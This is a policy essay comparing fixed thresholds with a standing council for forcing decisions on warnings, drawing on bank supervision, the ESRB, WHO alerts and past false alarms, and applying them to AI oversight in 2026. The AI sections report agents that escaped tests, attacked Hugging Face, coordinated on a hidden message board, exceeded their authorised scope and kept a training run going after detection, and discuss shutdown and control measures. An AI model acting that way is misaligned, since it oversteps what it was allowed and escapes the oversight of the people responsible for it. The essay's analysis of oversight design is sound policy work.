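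Silicon Valley Bank's failure exposed the same weakness in 2023. The bank's assets had nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Its capital still looked strong in 2022, as GAO notes in *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap*. Supervisors downgraded the bank that June and began preparing an enforcement action in August. According to a 2023 GAO review, also called *Bank Regulation*, they had not finished the action when the bank failed the following March. Signature Bank failed two days later, and GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) puts the estimated cost of the two failures at $22.5 billion.

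In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on signs other than capital. The regulators considered the idea but did not adopt it. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, and by February 2026 Congress had not acted.

### Europe's duty to act or explain

The European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010. According to the European Commission's *On the mission and organisation of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2014), the financial crisis had shown that supervisors worked too much within national borders and paid too little attention to how financial firms depended on one another.

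When the board sees a serious risk, it can issue a warning or recommend what should be done, but it cannot give orders. It can address a recommendation to the whole EU, a member state, the European Commission, or European and national supervisors. According to the ESRB's *Recommendations* page, the board decides case by case whether to publish, bearing in mind that publicity can encourage compliance. The recipients must then tell the board and the EU's main political institutions what they have done, or justify doing nothing, and the board grades their answers.

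In December 2021 the board recommended that Europe's financial supervisors prepare a system for coordinating their response to a cyberattack that threatened the whole financial sector. The supervisors did what the board asked, but took more than two and a half years to announce, in July 2024, that they would establish the system. Some of the delay was reasonable, because the system was meant to support a new EU law on digital resilience that did not apply until January 2025. The board published its final assessment of the part of the recommendation covering the system in August 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB compliance report on the establishment of EU-SCICF* (2025).

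Housing in Luxembourg is a better test of whether the board can get others to act on a danger. In November 2016 it warned that rising house prices and household debt had made the country vulnerable. In September 2019 it recommended legal limits on mortgage lending. Luxembourg passed a law allowing them that December, and the limits took effect in January 2021, just over four years after the warning. The government had drafted the law before the recommendation arrived, so the board can claim only part of the credit.

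In July 2024 the European Systemic Risk Board graded every authority fully or largely compliant with its recommendation on the countercyclical buffer, the extra capital that banks build up in good times to use in bad ones, according to A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024). The recommendation covers how authorities should choose the size of the buffer, so an authority can follow it carefully and still choose zero. Most EU countries had the buffer at zero when the pandemic arrived in 2020, which left their banks with little or none of this capital to draw on.

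The board's membership may also help to explain the good grades. The governors of the national central banks sit on it, and it often addresses recommendations to their institutions. Those institutions are more likely to carry out a recommendation their governors helped to write, but the governors may also be reluctant to recommend anything their institutions would find hard to carry out. The board is also not always strict about deadlines. For one recommendation, on sharing information about foreign banks' branches, it moved the deadline for recipients' reports from December 2023 to June 2025 (ESRB, *Summary Compliance Report*, 2026).

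### Declaring a health emergency

In January 2020 the WHO's highest formal alert was a public health emergency of international concern. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, define this as an extraordinary event that endangers public health in other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths. The WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency after receiving advice from a committee of outside experts.

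On 22 and 23 January 2020, a WHO emergency committee discussed a new coronavirus in China and disagreed about whether the outbreak met the definition of an international emergency (WHO, *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2020). Laboratories had confirmed fewer than 600 cases, almost all of them in China, and several members thought it was too early to declare one. Some were also uncomfortable choosing between an emergency and no emergency, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency.

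By the time the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, more than ten times as many as a week earlier, and 170 people had died. There were 83 cases in 18 other countries, but no deaths. All but seven of those patients had travelled in China, though the virus had passed from person to person in three of the countries. The committee agreed that the outbreak now met the definition, and WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) announced the emergency the same day.

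The division had delayed the declaration by a week, but it still came before the virus had killed anyone outside China. How governments responded to the warning mattered more than the delay. The committee had not recommended travel restrictions, but the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and Italy stopped flights from there. Such measures could delay the virus's spread, but many governments made little use of the extra time to expand testing or prepare their hospitals. An independent panel that reviewed the international response in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month.

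On 11 March Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic and complained of "alarming levels of inaction". The word "pandemic" had no legal force under the regulations, yet many governments closed schools and businesses within two weeks. They were not responding to the word alone, since by then hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing and other countries could foresee the same happening to them.

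According to Dahl, an intelligence briefer told President Trump on 23 January that the virus did not appear to be very deadly. By 7 February Trump was telling the journalist Bob Woodward that it was deadlier than even "your strenuous flus", but he continued to play it down in public. The virus was probably already spreading in the United States by then, at levels too low for the surveillance systems to detect. Dahl blames part of the failure on Trump's unwillingness to listen, but points out that this can't explain why many American states and other countries were also slow.

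South Korea was faster. On 27 January, three days before the WHO's declaration, health officials there asked companies to develop tests, and they approved the first on 4 February. After an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people in the country in 2015, the government had created a procedure for approving tests quickly in an emergency. South Korea's speed seems to have depended more on that recent experience and the prepared procedure than on the WHO's declaration.

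In June 2024, the WHO's member states added a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, to the regulations. It applies to an infectious disease that already qualifies as an international emergency and requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. The disease must also be spreading widely, exceeding health systems' capacity, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these.

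The amendments took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which rejected them. The director-general can declare the new level when the risk is high, without waiting for hospitals to fill. But the committee of January 2020 had suggested an intermediate alert for situations that were not yet clearly emergencies, whereas the new level is for situations worse than an ordinary emergency. It gives the WHO a stronger term to use but no power to penalise a government that ignores it.

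### The gap between warning and response

George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, examined why governments that receive early warning of a conflict often fail to prevent it. They argued that even a good warning may not lead to action, because a leader who takes it seriously has to choose among options that may be expensive, unpopular or dangerous. An ambiguous warning also gives the leader a respectable reason to wait. Researchers have since made impressive progress in forecasting conflicts, but they still complain that officials make too little use of the forecasts.

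Authorities may reject even a specific warning because they fear the consequences of acting on it. On 11 January 1994, about three months before the genocide in Rwanda began, the commander of the United Nations peacekeepers there, Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York about an informant inside a Hutu militia. The informant had been told to register the Tutsi in the capital and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He also knew where weapons were hidden. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but his superiors refused because they feared a repeat of Somalia, where two dozen peacekeepers had died the previous June after a weapons inspection.

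George and Holl's argument suggests that governments should prepare a response while they prepare to detect the danger. American bank regulators had a series of steps to follow, beginning with a plan to restore capital, so they did not have to invent a response during a crisis. South Korea already had its procedure for approving tests. Dallaire's superiors, by contrast, had to choose between a raid that might get peacekeepers killed and diplomatic steps that were unlikely to stop a militia.

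### How early can a binding rule be?

GAO's figures give a rough idea of the downside of making binding rules apply earlier. Nearly half of the banks that became undercapitalised failed within the period GAO studied, and only about one in 20 were open and out of trouble at the end of it. Few of the interventions can have been unnecessary, which also suggests that banks reached the threshold for intervention very late.

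Bad loans gave an earlier but weaker signal. GAO estimated that a typical bank had a 2.8 per cent chance of failing over the next year, rising to 7.8 per cent if its bad loans were one standard deviation higher. A rule that forced regulators to act at that level would have caught many problems sooner, but more than nine out of ten of the banks affected would have survived the year. Combining several signs worked better. In early 2008 GAO's combined model gave an average failure risk of about 20 per cent for banks that later failed without triggering the capital rules, compared with about 3 per cent for healthy banks. Still, most banks with a 20 per cent risk would be expected to survive the year.

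Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what action the rule requires. It would be absurd to close a bank because it has a 7.8 per cent chance of failing, but not to require it to explain its bad loans to a regulator within a month. A law can therefore require officials to act early if the action is modest, and reserve drastic steps for stronger evidence.

An examiner's judgement can also trigger a binding rule, without reference to a financial ratio. Since August 2023 the FDIC has required its examiners to consider stronger action whenever a bank has repeated a problem or left it uncorrected by the end of an examination cycle. The process can therefore begin long before capital falls, and the end of the cycle sets a deadline. GAO found that this rule would have made examiners consider stronger action against Signature Bank as early as 2019, four years before it failed. Examiners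 could still have decided not to act, and the FDIC told GAO that it intended to make escalation the expected response. GAO also asked the Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, to set measurable criteria for taking stronger action. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures.

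## Would fixed thresholds or a standing council do more to force decisions about AI?

Fixed thresholds have forced more decisions so far. In August 2026, a threshold in OpenAI's own safety rules led the company to restrict work on its most capable model. By early December, the task force that President Trump set up in October had mostly demanded reports and agreed on dates. But thresholds cover only the dangers somebody has already listed, and the companies they bind can rewrite them. A council could correct both weaknesses if it controlled the thresholds.

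### From canaries to yellow lines

*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed three AI equivalents of the canaries that warned coal miners of poisonous gas: a system that can work out for itself what problem to learn, fully autonomous driving, and a program that can answer complex queries in conversation. Chatbots reached the third within about three years, but nobody was required to act because the article covered only when people should start to worry.

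In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method for choosing warning signs. People pick a development they want warning of, such as AI that matches humans at most tasks. Experts then list the milestones it would require and draw an arrow from each milestone to any others it would help bring about. Milestones with many outgoing arrows make the best warning signs, or canaries, because progress on them would unlock several others. One candidate was flexible memory, which would let a system store what it learns and use it in new situations. The method depends on experts understanding how AI will develop, and AI could reach the same point by a route none of them drew.

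Two years later, Toby Shevlane and colleagues at AI companies and universities proposed testing models for danger directly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes tests for whether a model could do serious harm and whether it is inclined to. According to The Decoder, the researchers wanted developers to start testing as early as possible and to have policies for responding to the results. They also wanted governments to require outside audits. They warned that testing a model can miss risks that depend on the society around it.

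In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed a "yellow line" for AI capability. Models below it would need only basic testing, while models above it would need much stricter safeguards. The yellow line would sit below the "red lines" that an international group of scientists had already said AI should never cross, in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons development and deception.

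The yellow line has to be far enough below the red one to allow for delays in testing and in building safeguards. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, needs four months to build stronger safeguards, and sees scores on a hacking test rise by five points a month. The gap then has to be at least 35 points. If progress speeds up to ten points a month, the gap has to be 70 points, so a yellow line that was low enough one year can be too high the next. Yang and colleagues also point out that scientists would first have to agree on what the risks are and where the boundaries lie.

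### Developers' safety frameworks

Most thresholds now in use are in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Under an ideal framework, if a model reaches a certain capability, the company's safeguards must reach a matching standard, and if they can't, the company pauses.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that companies' actual frameworks fall well short of this. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty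 of the task can't explain a large part of the shortfall.

Many of the thresholds were too vague to force a decision. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for setting numerical thresholds, and typical wording referred to "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research was more specific. It would apply if, for several months, OpenAI could make improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could trick the model into helping them.

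The frameworks also contain little about combining evidence. No company had an established central team to coordinate all its risk management, and the median score for this was zero. OpenAI and Nvidia scored 75 per cent for their systems for tracking risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 50 per cent, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell how those three aggregated their data. Most companies scored close to zero on searching for previously unknown risks.

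A model can pass every test separately and still be worrying. Suppose a model is just below the threshold for hacking, breaks its operator's rules slightly more often than the previous model, and is better at recognising when it is being tested. It would pass under a framework that compares each result with a separate threshold, even though the results together suggest it may be more dangerous than its hacking score implies.

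The scores required judgement, and they measure only what companies had promised in writing, so a company might do better or worse in practice. However, written promises now have legal force in California, where a company can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, since a precise threshold is easier to violate.

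### How the thresholds worked in 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a Critical model could, roughly, find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that on 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

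OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. That was the right burden of proof. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had found themselves trying to prove that the flight was unsafe. Under OpenAI's rule, doubt was a reason to act, as Easterly wants it to be for her council, and no meeting with the government was needed.

The next decision is harder to assess because outsiders could not easily check it against a standard that OpenAI had set beforehand. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later the company began releasing it. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities. Stelling and colleagues had noted in 2025 that OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level but described the necessary security in detail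 only for High models. The company therefore had to settle what was safe enough for a Critical model while preparing to release one, and the release came 27 days after the first warning.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face attack. The new rules may well be stricter, but OpenAI writes them, tests its own models against them and earns money when those models are released.

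OpenAI's most drastic decision about a release seems to have had little to do with its Critical threshold. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff recognised a danger in how the model behaved, which the company's High and Critical cyber levels were not designed to measure because they describe what a model can do.

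Anthropic's policy change shows how easily a developer can remove a threshold's consequences. Its earlier policy promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a serious argument behind it, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But it makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. The older policy already had a milder version of this exception, which let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

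Anthropic has still paused some of its work since then. In August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A company can therefore act responsibly without a binding rule, but outsiders lose the ability to predict when it will.

### The collaborative that Easterly built

Easterly's main evidence for a council is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA launched in August 2021 with companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It had a firmer legal basis than her council would, because Congress had told CISA earlier that year to create a joint planning office. Its first big test came in December, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of other programs. Members exchanged findings as they worked, and CISA published a shared list of affected products.

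The collaborative later turned to AI. In 2024 it held two exercises in which companies and officials rehearsed an AI security incident, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about real ones. This supports Easterly's claim that competitors will cooperate when the government brings them together. But sharing remained voluntary, and the playbook mainly covered attacks on AI systems, not agents that exceed their instructions.

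Politico reported in 2024 that outside experts had stopped taking part in the collaborative, some because they thought CISA managed it badly and others because they feared a political backlash against the agency. CISA's own advisory committee recommended clearer membership criteria and more focus on operations. As with most prevention, it is hard to say how many attacks the collaborative stopped.

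Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, says in FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) that the strongest incentive for companies to share information is seeing the government act on it. That supports Easterly's view that the collaborative lacked consequences. It also means that companies could come to share less with a council that meets every week but decides nothing.

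The agency that ran the collaborative has since become weaker, so a new council could not simply borrow the old one's people. Semafor's *‘The new era is here’* reports that a third of CISA's staff left in the first five months of Trump's second term and that the agency had not had a permanent director at any point in that term.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Before October, no single office led the government's work on AI security. According to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the June executive order gave no role to the National Security Council, which often coordinates work across departments. In April, Vice President Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, personally questioned technology executives about the security of their models.

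Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton, on 4 October. Its three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, among the members. The outside participants include David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, who was national security adviser in 2001. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

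Its charter gives it 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says it will review how companies report incidents and recommend improvements under the government's existing powers. Officials said it would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. The White House can extend its term or transfer its work to an agency. The charter raises the possibility of legally requiring developers to report security breaches, but the final report must also consider the effects of excessive regulation.

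The task force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Counting from that meeting, the task force's own report is due around 12 February 2027, and it had not appeared by early December.

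| Feature | Easterly's council | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Weekly | No public schedule; reported meetings on 15 October, 12 November and 3 December |
| Who attends | Security officials and developers' technical leaders | Senior officials and a few outsiders; developers attend some meetings |
| Evidence | Incidents, near misses, new capabilities and foreign intelligence | Intelligence through Clayton; a reporting system for developers is unfinished |
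| What it produces | A classified assessment every week | One report after 120 days, plus a study by science advisers |
| Decision-maker | One White House official who must decide what happens next | Clayton leads and recommends; Trump and Wiles receive the findings |
| Power to order tests | More government testing, though companies could refuse access | No new power |
| Duration | Permanent | 120 days, with a possible extension |

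Several members of the Super Intelligence Force already sit in the cabinet, a clear advantage over the group that handled terrorist threats in 2001, which had to report through deputies. But the force works more like a commission of inquiry than a warning centre. It can recommend how the government should handle future incidents, but nobody has said that it must reach a decision about current ones.

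It lacks power over testing partly because of the June order. In its summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stresses that the order creates no mandatory licensing or approval before release. So Clayton, like Easterly's official, could have a model retested only if its developer agreed.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, shortly before Trump created the task force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

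On 3 December the companies and the government set dates, which CNA lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
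| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These four deadlines are for procedures, and none of them covers what a company must do if the auditor finds a problem. A company could therefore meet them all while its models became harder to control. The auditor could still matter a great deal, since an outsider who examined a sample of agents' transcripts each month might have found the visa applications long before Anthropic did. But the company hires the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

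It is also unclear who would notice if a company missed a date. In early October El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton and Cairncross have since taken charge of a working group on it, but the accord appears to have no legal force.

### How each design fails

A threshold covers only the dangers that people thought of when they set it. When an OpenAI team found the agents' message board in May, the discovery did not show a new level of capability, so a rule based on cyber capability would not have applied. Developers could add thresholds for behaviour. For example, if an agent takes control of a machine outside its task, similar tests could stop until someone outside the team approves a restart. That rule would have applied to OpenAI's cyber tests on 5 July, three days before the agents escaped.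 Developers could have written it without predicting an attack on Hugging Face, though they would still have had to think of the rule in advance.

A council is better at this part of the work because it can discuss an event that fits no category and consider what else might follow. But its members can be too close to the industry. The task force's charter leaves the main responsibility for managing risk with the companies. Sacks, the venture capitalist, also co-chairs the science advisers who are writing the study of AI risk. Bessent, another member, has called prominent AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. This doesn't prove that the task force will ignore a danger, but the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the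 administration's openness to outside interests and its cuts to agencies undermined trust in its oversight.

Easterly's council would have a more direct version of the problem, because developers would be full members and would supply most of the evidence and much of the expertise needed to interpret it. A company could argue in good faith that its incident was a fluke, and officials might have nobody at the meeting who could contradict it. Adding independent researchers with security clearances would help, as would letting government testers present their findings first.

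Leaders can also ignore a council, as they can ignore the European Systemic Risk Board or a WHO declaration, and secrecy makes this easier. If a classified assessment warned of an attack and the White House did nothing, the public might learn of the warning only from an inquiry after the attack. A published threshold is easier to monitor. OpenAI had said publicly what it would do at the Critical level, so journalists and researchers could compare its conduct with its promise, even though the promise was incomplete. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the evidence includes foreign intelligence or unfixed software flaws, but the government could still publish how many warnings the council issued and how many led to action.

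The two designs would work better together than either would alone. The council could write and revise the thresholds, using each near miss to work out which rule would have caught it. It could tighten a threshold at once, but would have to publish its reasons and wait some months before loosening one. This would make it harder to relax a rule just before a release that the rule would have delayed. Companies would object that a hasty rule could stop useful work for months, so early thresholds should lead to modest, easily reversed steps, such as an extra test.

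Making those thresholds binding would require a law, and Easterly presents it as an advantage that her plan doesn't need one. Without a law, a council could still publish thresholds and ask each developer to follow them or explain why not. The European board's record suggests this would work slowly and mostly with companies that already agreed.

### Preparing the response

Neither fixed thresholds nor a standing council helps without a prepared response. Thomas Woodside made this point about AI in CSET (2024), an early proposal for a warning system from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At the time, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report safety-test results for their most powerful models. Woodside urged Congress to make this requirement law because a later president could cancel the order, as Trump did in January 2025.

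Woodside also suggested powers that Congress could add to go with the reports. Congress could require a developer to offer a model with sophisticated hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical infrastructure. This would give defenders a head start without withdrawing anything from the public. Congress could also let the government halt a dangerous system's development or use, perhaps for a limited time. That power would need a definition of "dangerous" that could withstand a legal challenge within days.

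The proposed Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would let the secretary of homeland security issue emergency orders after certain AI incidents and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying one, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A company would have 15 days to report using a shutdown capability covered by the bill. Such a law would give Easterly's official a real threat, but only for the most serious cases. An official who expects a lawsuit over every order will probably use the power rarely.

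Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would go much further and halt the development of advanced AI internationally. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction on the current path. They also argue, more narrowly, that governments should build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work before deciding whether to use them, because building them takes time. One can accept this argument without sharing the institute's fear of extinction. The main objection is that a means of stopping AI everywhere would require extensive monitoring of computer chips, and a government could abuse it. The case for a domestic emergency plan is easier to accept.

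The October federal guidance, as National Law Review explains, advises developers to build ways to block or terminate agents quickly, hold drills, and restart work only when their leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent, because the agent can hold passwords and permissions for many other services. Responders need a current list of these so they can cancel them together.

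Few companies had promised to rehearse any of this when Stelling and colleagues read their frameworks, though Nvidia had committed to regular safety drills. The 20 September incident shows why preparation matters. If California is right that the training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the agent, the warning worked, but OpenAI lacked a response that somebody could have programmed in advance.

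## What has it cost to act on warnings that proved wrong?

Acting on wrong warnings has caused harm ranging from a few minutes of fear to a war. The harm has depended more on what people did about the warning, and whether they could stop when the danger failed to appear, than on how wrong the warning was.

### The swine flu that never spread

In early February 1976, a sick army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died after refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in samples from him and three other recruits. Blood tests later suggested that as many as 500 men at the camp had caught the virus. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had any immunity to swine flu. But investigators found no human outbreak anywhere else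 in the world.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the health secretary who inherited the problem, reconstructs what happened next. Most of CDC's outside advisers seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not discuss these figures when they met in March. One adviser, Russell Alexander, suggested stockpiling a vaccine until there was more evidence, but so mildly that some colleagues barely remembered it. CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford announced the programme that month.

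The decision to produce the vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. They would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point, and could not then have resumed production for several months, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). The decision to inject the vaccine could have waited, but Sencer's memo set the same two-week deadline for both decisions.

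In July Ford asked whether anything had changed. Most specialists felt a pandemic was becoming less likely every week, but his assistant health secretary again told him that one was possible and its probability unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'", so Ford had no reason to reconsider.

More than 40 million people received the swine flu vaccine between 1 October and 16 December 1976. Officials then suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 532 patients with the syndrome who had recently been vaccinated. It attributed just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations to the vaccine, which implies about 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg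 give the risk of death as one in two million, or about 20 deaths. The programme had a budget of $137 million, and the expected pandemic did not occur.

A reasonable vaccination programme could become a bad one if the chance of a pandemic fell. Suppose that the 40 million vaccinations would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic (an invented figure). The side effect probably killed about 20 people. At a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, the bottom of the advisers' range, the vaccinations would have saved 200 lives on average, ten times that number. If the chance had fallen to 0.1 per cent by the autumn, they would have saved ten on average, about half as many as the side effect probably killed.

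Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have made the vaccine but waited to use it until an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. They also wanted officials to decide at the start what evidence would make them change course, which was Alexander's underlying question. Sencer and Millar reply that flu might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate against it, and that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. Some sceptical state officials claimed they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow. Sencer and Millar still accept that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate.

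Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, found that the World Health Organization's decision to wait reflected limits on how much vaccine its member states could produce. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the organization judged the danger better.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, and probably had as much as 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the United States invaded in March 2003, its investigators found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons. The WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

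Analysts had drawn a confident conclusion from doubtful evidence. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium, though specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for rockets. The informant Curveball described mobile germ laboratories. Satellite photographs seemed to show more activity at suspected chemical sites, but the commission found that this might only have meant that satellites were photographing the sites more often. Counts of AI incidents can similarly rise because people are looking for incidents more often, even if no more are happening.

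In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised analysts for "layering", or basing new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the doubts attached to them. The 2002 estimate did include dissenting views, such as the State Department's view that the evidence did not show a revived nuclear programme. Easterly would also have her council record the evidence against each scenario, but Iraq shows that leaders can read such a document and still remember only the alarming part.

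Analysts were readier to believe the story because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further advanced than the CIA had thought. *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (Colby and Baker, 2014) says that, in the atmosphere after 9/11, the administration was already persuaded that it had to deal with Iraq. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the inquiry had left the White House's part in the failure unresolved, so it was unclear whether analysts needed more pushing from their leaders or had already had too much.

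The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney set out a rule in November 2001, during a discussion of whether Pakistani scientists were helping al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. If there was a 1 per cent chance that they were, Cheney said, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond. It is sensible to take a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack seriously, but treating it as a certainty removes any reason to weigh the harm and expense of the response or to look for better evidence first.

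Better evidence on Iraq was arriving before the invasion. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002, and less than two weeks before the invasion their chief nuclear inspector reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Nearly 4,500 American troops died in the war, and Iraq Body Count, which compiles reported deaths, had recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths by the end of 2011. The faulty intelligence was the main public reason for invading, though not the only reason.

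### Two nuclear attacks that weren't happening

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. A technician had put a training tape into a live computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack.

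The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives two reasons why the alarm went no further. Tension between the superpowers was fairly low, so some officers doubted the warning from the start, and radar stations detected no missiles. The radars were a useful check because they did not depend on the computer containing the tape, while a second screen fed by that computer would have shown the same false attack.

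After more false alarms in 1980, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated system would sometimes mislead them, but that there was "no chance" of anyone taking "irretrievable actions" on ambiguous computer data, according to a memo published by Time. The 1979 response was reversible, since bomber crews could leave their planes again. It was still risky because the Soviet Union might have noticed the preparations and begun its own.

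The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a worse time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. In 1981 the head of the KGB had made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" preparations for one, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). An organisation with those orders will tend to interpret ambiguous signs as preparations for an attack.

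That night a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently caused the false alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, but he later said he had been only about half sure it was false.

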